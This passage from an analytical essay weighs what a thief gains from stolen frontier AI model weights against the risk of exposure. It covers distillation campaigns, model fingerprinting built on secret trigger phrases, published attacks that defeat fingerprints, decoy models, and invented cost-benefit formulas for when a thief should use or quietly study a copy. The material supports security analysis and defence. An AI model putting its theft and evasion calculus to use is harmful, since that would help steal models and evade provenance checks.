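Post-training methods can transfer extremely well, as the human-feedback example shows, but a thief mostly gets the results of those methods rather than the methods themselves. A paying customer can observe many of the same results, though not the raw reasoning, which helped only sometimes in OpenAI's experiment. Developers also redo post-training for each new model, so the details go out of date quickly.

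The data mix gets a low grade because anyone can analyse a published tokenizer, and because knowing the proportions is of limited use without the training text itself. The best mix for a model that writes code may also be wrong for one that talks to customers.

Knowing a model's capability level can help rival researchers by showing them that something is possible, though it doesn't give them a technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders notice and copy easily. But anyone can see what is possible from a released model, and a level measured on a stolen copy soon describes an outdated model.

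A model trained on its developer's research notes could help a rival more than any of the four, because it might recite optimizer settings and failed experiments. The commenter's doubt about this is reasonable but inconclusive, because a model that doesn't tell customers its developer's secrets may have learned in post-training to withhold them. Only someone with the weights or knowledge of the training data could determine whether a particular model contains such secrets.

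### What a rival can get without the weights

An open developer's paper often helps a rival more than its weights do. DeepSeek's paper on V4, for example, contains the training recipe, which V4-Pro's weights do not. Stolen weights help more when the developer publishes little, as American frontier companies now usually do. Even then, they help only where they reveal something open developers haven't already worked out for themselves.

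Rivals can use distillation to copy capabilities from closed models without stealing their weights. The most detailed official account is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It says Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning.

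The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, and bases this judgement on the scale and sophistication of their campaigns. It says the campaigns shorten development and cut costs significantly, but the summary of its findings gives no figures. Some details are imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. R1 came out early that year, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original, though it could have contributed to later versions of V3. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

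Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. If the average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of K2-Horizon's pretraining text. However, the number of exchanges is 17 times the number of examples in the largest post-training set for OLMo 2. Distillation on this scale can replace much of the work of post-training, but the distiller still has to pretrain a good base model or get one from somebody else.

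Distillation's contribution is hard to separate from that of good engineering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to its own algorithmic innovations, and they count distillation from reasoning models as one of these. The advisory calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final run and excluded earlier research. Chinese companies aren't alone in using distillation. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

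Distilled models seem to fall short of the originals. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that companies distilling American models could not replicate their full capabilities but could sell similar models more cheaply. Kimi K3 fits that description. Moonshot claims it is on par with Claude Fable 5, according to Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, but American and British testers found it well behind the strongest American models at hacking. Distillation isn't necessarily the reason, since K3 may also have been developed with less computing power.

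### Stolen documents and recruited staff

Documents and people can supply information that a model's weights lack. Linwei Ding, a Google employee, took files covering the company's own TPU chips, systems built on GPUs (the chips most AI companies use), a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Nobody could reconstruct any of this from a finished model's weights. A 2025 indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000, and prosecutors presented over 2,000 pages at trial.

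Ding also offered his own know-how. A document from Zhisuan, a company he founded in China, mentioned experience with Google's system of 10,000 chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as Mint quotes from the indictment. The trial established that he stole trade secrets, but not whether anybody could have built a working system from them. The material on TPUs would help little without TPUs, but more companies should be able to use the material on GPU systems. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

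The judge upheld Ding's trade-secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding nevertheless kept uploading files for almost a year. His case fits the views of the 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted. The experts rated former employees, exposed passwords and social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) as feasible routes even for amateurs. They were most concerned about human intelligence. Researchers talk about their work at conferences and dinners, and may not realise which details are secret.

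The study also describes a hypothetical company where someone pastes a training recipe, with its settings and the analysis behind them, into a shared Slack channel. An intruder with just one account that can access the channel could read a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Real intruders have reached Slack channels at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A rival that mainly wants to know how to train models would do better to go after the recipe than the weights, which take up several terabytes. Banerjee adds that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets already.

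### What only the weights supply

A copy of the weights would still help a rival that has documents, an informant and thousands of accounts, mainly by providing reliable evidence of what the developer actually built. A former employee may misremember the design. A stolen document may describe a design that the company dropped, or the developer may have planted it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include deliberate misinformation among the measures a company can take against leading state-backed attackers. If an informant says that a model has 192 experts per layer and a document gives the number as 128, the router's shape will show which is right.

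Developers can tamper with distilled data too. The agencies' advisory recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security lists measures such as giving less detailed reasoning, making the style inconsistent and quietly sending suspects to a weaker model. A customer who gets a poor answer can't be sure whether the model is weak or the developer has degraded the answer. Someone running the stolen weights doesn't have that problem, although the developer could have trained the model to hide an ability.

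The weights also let a rival compare a secret model's size with its performance. Suppose the rival's own model needs 100 billion active parameters to reach a certain score on a private coding test, and the stolen model reaches it with 20 billion. The developer has evidently found a way to get more from each parameter, through the design, the data or the amount of training. The weights may not show which, but the rival now knows that a fivefold difference exists and roughly where to look. Public tests of a closed model give its score but not its size, and most leaked documents would give neither for a very recent model.

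A stolen copy also gives a rival richer training material than the developer's service does. A customer usually sees only the token the model picked, while someone running the copy can see the probability of every candidate. If the model gave "rose" 60% and "increased" 35%, a student model can learn from both numbers and from those for all the other tokens. The rival also gets the model's full reasoning and has no account limits. Rivals already train models on other models' outputs, which is called distillation. A copy makes this more efficient but doesn't open up a new kind of research.

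None of these findings would teach a rival how to run a large training project. They are most useful to a developer that already knows a lot and wants to check its guesses.

### Who can act on a finding

An insight is useful only to somebody with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress. A simple estimate shows how sharply the value depends on budget. Let s be the share of computation that a stolen design would save, q the chance that it works in the rival's own models, B the rival's spending on training before the idea becomes public, and T the cost of testing it. The expected gain is

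q × s × B − T

Suppose the design cuts training costs by 10%, has a 30% chance of carrying over and costs $3 million to test. A company that will spend $500 million on training can expect to gain $12 million by testing it. One that will spend $20 million should expect to lose $2.4 million, and would do better to ignore the finding. The smaller company could run a cheaper test, but it would have fewer engineers to interpret the result.

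Most thieves therefore couldn't use the findings directly. A criminal group has no training programme to improve. A state with few advanced chips could run a stolen model on a modest scale but couldn't train a successor. Banerjee gives Russia as an example of a country without the chips to compete commercially. Such thieves could still sell an insight to somebody better equipped, or use it to close one specific gap, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. A single post-training technique would suit that purpose, since it often takes few resources to apply to a free open-weight model.

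The best-equipped developers can use almost anything they find, but they are also the most likely to have thought of it already. DeepSeek would probably recognise most of an American company's architecture and might learn only from the one or two unfamiliar parts. A well-funded developer slightly behind the leaders, with good engineers but too few chips, would probably gain the most. Such a company would find it harder to spend money on more computing power instead of saving computation, because export controls limit how many chips it can buy.

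How much a rival developer learns also depends on who holds the stolen copy. An intelligence service may not want to hand the weights to a company, because more people could then leak the fact of the theft. A design detail is much easier to pass on. An official could tell a laboratory to try a certain kind of attention layer without saying why, and the laboratory could test the suggestion like any other. Findings that need the whole model, such as its raw reasoning, are harder to share this way. American officials have also planned to pass intelligence to companies, though for defence. Kratsios said the government would tell AI developers about the tactics used in distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

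### A design detail and a capability estimate

A laboratory can test a design detail by training two small models, one with it and one without. If the detail doesn't help, the laboratory loses a few days of computing time. A government has no comparable way to test an estimate of how capable a rival's model is. It has to use the estimate in decisions about defending networks, buying chips, restricting exports or negotiating, and may not learn for years whether it judged correctly.

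The value of an estimate therefore comes from the decisions it changes. Suppose a government can protect its networks against a new kind of AI attack at cost C, and would otherwise lose L if the rival's secret model can carry out such attacks. Officials put the chance that it can at p. Without better information they should pay for protection if pL is greater than C, so the expected cost is the smaller of C and pL. If they knew the answer for certain, they would pay C only when the model was dangerous, and the expected cost would be pC. Knowing is worth

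min(C, pL) − pC

Suppose protection costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion loss. If officials think the chance of that loss is 10%, finding out for certain whether it would happen is worth $900 million to them. At 1% it is worth $90 million, because they wouldn't have bought protection and would probably have been right. At 90% it is worth $100 million, because they would have bought protection anyway. Information about the risk is therefore most valuable to a government that is close to undecided.

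A test of a stolen copy can show that the model has a capability but can't rule one out, because a score is only a lower bound. A failed attack should therefore make officials lower p, but not to zero. The test is more valuable to a government that fears it has underestimated a rival than to one looking for reassurance.

Governments can also make do with far less detail than laboratories. A slightly wrong setting for position encoding may be useless to a laboratory, but an estimate that a rival is four to seven months ahead can be enough for a government to decide whether to hurry a two-year defence programme. The government also needs no training chips, data or research staff beyond what it takes to run and test the copy. A country with no significant AI industry could use a capability estimate as well as China or the United States could, and might need it more, since it has no laboratory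 of its own from which to learn what is coming.

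## Studying the model versus putting it to use

A laboratory may study a stolen model to learn its design, and a government may study one to learn how capable it is, but either can also use the same copy for work such as writing software. The only tradeoffs between study and use are in computing power, skilled staff and secrecy.

There is usually enough computing power to study a stolen model and put it to use at the same time. AISI's tests on its simulated company network used at most a billion tokens per model, which a server producing 5,000 tokens a second gets through in 2.3 days. Serving thousands of users takes many such servers, so giving one to the analysts for a month leaves nearly all of that capacity in place.

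Staff are scarcer, especially in a small intelligence service, but much of their work serves both purposes. Engineers have to get the model running before anyone can test or use it, and people who use it every day soon learn what it is good at.

Secrecy is the main source of conflict between studying stolen weights and using them. Outsiders can't see tests run on an isolated machine, but some kinds of use leave evidence with other people.

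| What the thief does with the copy | Who outside might notice |
|---|---|
| Tests it on an isolated machine | Nobody, unless an insider talks |
| Translates intercepted messages or writes internal software | Hardly anybody |
| Trains its own models on the copy's answers | Anyone who examines those models after release |
| Breaks into foreign networks | The targets and the security firms they hire |
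| Sells access or publishes the weights | The developer and everybody else |

An intelligence service that used the stolen model only to sort and translate its own files would risk little more than one that only studied it. Studying the model and using it conflict most when the use reaches customers or other people's computers.

### How use can expose a theft

Models have habits, such as favourite phrases, typical mistakes and odd answers to odd questions, and people who know a model well can recognise them. In 2024 a model called Llama3-V appeared without crediting the one it was built on, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Outsiders exposed the connection by comparing the two models' answers, and Llama3-V was eventually withdrawn, according to Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*

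A model's habits are ambiguous evidence of theft because distillation also passes them on. If a Chinese model answers like Claude, its developer may have trained it on Claude's answers, bought through ordinary accounts. Comparing the weights would show whether they were stolen, since two separately trained models don't end up with the same billions of numbers, but Anthropic can do that only if the thief publishes the file.

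A developer can also plant evidence, which researchers call a fingerprint, in its model. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. The developer can later type the phrase into a suspicious service and check for that response. A fingerprint distinguishes theft from distillation better than a model's habits do, because a company that only collects the model's answers would almost never happen to enter the secret phrase.

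*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a paradox in the simplest fingerprints. To make the planted answer survive later training, the developer trains the model on a strange-looking question until it memorizes a fixed reply, but this leaves statistical oddities that others can detect. *KinGuard* instead teaches the model a body of knowledge and later checks whether the model understands it. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) uses membership inference to help the owner. The owner trains the model on some ordinary text, then tests whether the probabilities a suspect model assigns to that text suggest it was trained on it. The test needs those probabilities, which a service may not reveal. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the signature over many ordinary-looking questions, so the owner can rebuild it even when some answers are missing or unclear. All three papers report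 good results for their own methods.

A sudden improvement in someone's hacking or software is the weakest clue that they are using a stolen model. They may instead have rented or downloaded a model, or improved their own methods. American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media the gains came from changes to the architecture, not from distillation. Either explanation could account for the rise in scores, and so could theft, though nobody has alleged it.

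### How far to trust a match

A well-designed fingerprint rarely flags an unrelated model as stolen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer plants ten secret questions and that an unrelated model gives the planted answer to any one of them 1% of the time. If the developer requires at least three matches, an unrelated model passes by accident about once in 9,000 checks. Someone who checks 1,000 services running unrelated models still has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, so they need to confirm any positive result with a second, separate set of questions.

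Missing a stolen model is much more likely. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten published fingerprinting schemes. In one scheme, 65% of the identifying questions stopped working, and in the other nine, between 94% and 100% did. In the example above, losing 65% would leave three or four matches out of ten on average, which is about enough, while losing 94% would leave fewer than one. Developers can therefore take a match seriously but should not be very reassured by the lack of one. They also need to be able to query the suspected copy, which they can't do if an intelligence service keeps it to itself.

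Some methods also allow false accusations, because a dishonest accuser can find questions that appear to show a match with somebody else's model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a defence called FIT-Print, which ties the test to a signature specific to the owner's model. An accusation against a foreign state would also have to persuade governments that can't see the secret questions in advance, so a developer might want to give the questions to a neutral party before any theft occurs.

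Even a genuine match shows only that the suspect model descends from the developer's, not who copied the file or when. Miqu, for instance, came from a client that Mistral had given it to.

### What discovery costs the thief

Once a developer knows that its weights have been stolen, it will probably tighten security. Banerjee thinks this might leave attackers with only "one chance", but he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. If thieves can still get back in, they lose little by being discovered.

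Developers seem to have room to tighten their security. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The story relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't confirm it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues associate the top two levels of protection for algorithmic insights with measures such as isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company with none of these measures might accept some of them after a confirmed theft. But buildings and vetting programmes take a long time to set up, so the thief might lose access gradually.

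No public case shows how much losing access to stolen models slows a developer, but the crackdown on distillation offers a rough comparison. Z.AI missed its November 2026 target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models three or four times the size. If that is right, Z.AI kept making progress after losing access, but more slowly.

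The comparison is limited because new American restrictions on overseas computing arrived at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation hurts sooner because it affects the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on computing power hurt the big pretraining runs behind flagship models. For a rival laboratory, losing access to stolen weights would probably be similar to being blocked from distillation. An intelligence service would lose the ability to study the next model.

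Discovery can also bring retaliation, though not reliably. The American agencies' September advisory on distillation publicly named the companies it accused. But in June 2026 the Trump administration had held off on the harsher step of adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. An interagency panel had approved the additions, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. Neither episode involved stolen weights. A proven theft of a frontier model might draw a stronger response, but a thief could reasonably expect trade and diplomatic concerns to soften it.

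An accusation would hurt companies that rely on overseas computing more than those that train at home. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu (Z.AI) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese processors. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, some operators of overseas data centres will need American permission to keep serving Chinese customers, and officials will decide case by case. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all overseas computing.

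### Weighing gain against loss

Armed forces have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have. American military doctrine for cyberspace operations calls it intelligence gain/loss. An attack on an enemy network can reveal that somebody has been reading it, so commanders are supposed to assess, wherever practicable, how much future intelligence they would lose by attacking. They weigh the risks of the operation against other ways of reaching the same objective. According to the doctrine, this is harder when other agencies and allies depend on the same source.

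A thief with stolen weights is most likely to overlook other ways of doing the same job. If an open-weight model or an ordinary account would work nearly as well, using the stolen copy adds risk for very little gain. Using it can also affect other agencies. A military unit that used the copy to attack a network would benefit, but a separate intelligence service might lose its access to the developer's systems.

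The best-known example comes from the Second World War. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read high-grade enemy messages, many of them enciphered on German Enigma machines, and the Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra. In the Mediterranean these messages gave the routes and sailing times of convoys supplying Axis forces in North Africa. The British usually sent an aircraft to "discover" a convoy before attacking it, so that the Axis would blame the aircraft.

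Restraint didn't always work as planned. In June 1941 the Admiralty knew where several German supply ships were in the Atlantic and decided to leave two of them alone so that the loss of the others would look less suspicious. British ships then ran into both by chance. The British official history found no support in the records for the most famous story of restraint, that Churchill let Coventry be bombed in 1940 to protect Ultra. That story comes from a 1974 memoir by F. W. Winterbotham, an intelligence officer.

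In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could hardly read their messages again until December. The loss showed the value of protecting the source. German investigators kept concluding that Enigma was safe, and the navy made the change out of general caution. A thief inside an AI company should also expect to lose access this way, even if no one has discovered the theft.

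Ultra supplied a stream of new messages that discovery could have cut off. A thief keeps a stolen model even if the developer discovers the theft, so discovery threatens only later thefts. Secrecy is therefore worth most to a thief that expects to copy the next model too.

### How each kind of value fades

Using a stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until freely downloadable models catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

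Four months may be too short an estimate of the gap. Epoch AI equated the average gap of 8 index points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who test Chinese models privately often run them through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

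The lag between open and closed models also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on hacking in October 2026 and about seven months on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the lag in hacking as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same skills become available without safeguards. A thief who uses a stolen model immediately takes that time away from them. But any attack that looked beyond the ability of open models could also warn defenders to hurry.

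A capability estimate loses most of its value as soon as the rival finishes a better model. If the rival releases a major model every six months, as Moonshot has, an estimate made halfway through the cycle stays current for about three months. After that, it is still useful as one point in a trend.

A design insight can stay useful much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, but that others may do so for years. If an idea has a 10% chance of becoming public each month, it stays private for ten months on average. At 3%, it stays private for almost three years, and a developer that trains a new model every six months could use one insight in five or six models. Memorized customer text varies most in how long it stays sensitive, since a password can expire within days while a submarine design can stay sensitive for decades.

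A thief that expects the copy to be useful for only a few months has a reason to use it quickly. But most of what the thief can learn from the copy is just as valuable if the thief keeps quiet about having it.

### A worked decision

A simple calculation can show when use is worth the risk. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose using the copy is worth 10 units in the first month and falls evenly to zero in the sixth, so the monthly values are 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, or 30 in total. Each month of use carries a chance r of exposing the theft, and exposure costs the thief future access to the developer's models, which is worth F. After n months the expected loss is

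F × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

With F at 100 and a monthly risk r of 5%, six months of use have an expected loss of 26.5. The gain is 30, so using the model is slightly better than quiet study. At 10% a month, the expected loss is 46.9, and quiet study is better. The two options are equal at a monthly risk of about 5.8%. The calculation leaves out the value of studying the copy because the thief can study it in either case.

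A sensible thief would stop before six months, however, because use in the sixth month is worth nothing but still adds risk. At a monthly risk of 5%, stopping after three months gives the thief 24 units of use for an expected loss of 14.3, a net gain of 9.7, compared with 3.5 for six months. At 10% a month, even a single month only breaks even. A brief, intense period of use may therefore be the best plan when the monthly risk is low, and would also give the victim less time to notice.

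The next table varies how many months free models need to catch up. The value of use still starts at 10 a month and falls evenly to zero in the last month, and future access is still worth 100.

| Lag of free models | Total value of use | Expected loss at 5% a month | Expected loss at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 | 18.5 | 34.4 |
| 6 months | 30 | 26.5 | 46.9 |
| 12 months | 60 | 46.0 | 71.8 |

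Changing the lag doesn't change which option is better in any row. A longer lag makes the copy useful for longer, but it also gives the developer more months to notice. The value of future access matters much more. If future access were worth 50 instead of 100, the expected losses over six months would be 13.2 and 23.4, and putting the model to use would be better at both levels of risk. At 200, the losses would be 53.0 and 93.7, and quiet study would be better at both.

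In the formula, r should include only the extra risk that use creates, because the developer might discover the break-in from its own logs anyway. F should be lower if the thief would probably lose access soon for other reasons, such as an employee leaving. It should be higher if exposure would also bring sanctions or spoil findings whose value depends on the victim not knowing. For example, a government could change its plans if it learned that a rival had read its reports, which the model had memorized.

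Use could also be worth much more than 10 in the first month. Banerjee's example is an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast, which would let a lagging country catch up. If use were worth 50 in the first month, the six-month total would be 150, more than the thief would lose even if exposure were certain. Using the model would then be the better choice at any level of risk, provided the thief has enough chips and researchers to benefit.

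### Decoys and planted material

The victim can also shape what the thief learns. According to American cyberspace doctrine, defenders who find an intruder may sometimes do better to watch them than to expel them. An AI developer could do the same, and could leave something for the intruder to take, so a thief who sees no reaction can't assume that nobody has noticed.

The easiest decoy to make is probably an old model under a new name, since the developer already has one. A thief who mistook it for the current flagship would underestimate the developer's progress by a generation. A developer could also add false documents to a model's training data, such as research notes that describe a failed method as a success. In the real model, these notes might also mislead the developer's own users, including its staff. Putting them only in a separate decoy avoids that problem.

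A high score on a private capability test is genuine, because a decoy can't solve problems that are beyond its weights, but a low score may come from a decoy. Suppose a thief thinks there is a 10% chance that the copy is a decoy. If every decoy scores badly and real flagships score badly on 20% of such tests, a bad score raises that chance to about 36%. A government that hoped to find its rival behind would have the most reason to doubt a low score.

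Design findings are fairly safe to use, because a laboratory can test them at little expense before relying on them. Even a decoy has a real architecture, though perhaps one the developer has abandoned. Memorized text is the hardest to check, because a planted report about a ministry's plans would look the same as a real one, and the thief can't run an experiment to tell them apart.

Checking one stolen item against another from the same victim doesn't help much. In the Second World War, German intelligence relied on agents in Britain who were secretly working for MI5, the British security service. Their reports often supported one another because the British coordinated them. An AI developer could likewise make a decoy model agree with a planted document. The thief needs a check that the victim doesn't control. If the model is on public sale, comparing the stolen copy's answers with those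 from an ordinary account is a partial check, although the developer controls that service too. An unreleased model has no public version to compare.

Planted material can also expose a thief who only studies the model. Suppose a developer invents a project name and includes it in only one model's training data. If the name later turns up in a foreign official's question or a rival's search history, the developer has good reason to suspect theft. The thief can study the model without being noticed, but risks exposure by acting on the findings, which have little value otherwise. The British faced a similar problem with Ultra, their wartime intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, and had to find a second explanation for what they knew before they could use it.

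### Which thieves lean which way

A major intelligence service with lasting access to the developer's systems should lean towards studying the stolen model quietly, as long as it values getting the next model more than a few months' use of this one. It can still use the copy internally. Its government may also prefer not to give trading partners proof of a theft that they could respond to.

A rival laboratory has reasons both to study a stolen model and to put it to use. The copy's answers and probabilities are good training material, and the laboratory can use the design in several future models. But it also has to release products, and each release gives the victim something to examine. A company that depends on foreign chips or customers would have the most to lose if the theft were discovered.

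Criminals tend to use or sell stolen weights rather than study them, and they have less to gain from a second theft if they can sell the first copy. Banerjee suggests that other states might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that it would be worth that much when open models are only a couple of months behind. Criminal buyers could also use open models, which cost far less to run than closed ones and have safeguards that users can easily get around, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

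Hacktivists who want everyone to have the model would publish it and give up secrecy at once. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish it because of the diplomatic consequences.

A disgruntled employee who copies the weights once and leaves has no future access to protect, which favours using the weights over studying them. But the employee may be easy to identify and faces prison, which a foreign intelligence officer usually avoids.

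War could quickly change a state's choice. A government that expects to fight within months may value an immediate advantage in hacking far more than a look at next year's model. It would also have less to fear from sanctions if its trade were about to collapse anyway. An intelligence service that had quietly studied a model for a year might then use it to attack every network it could reach.
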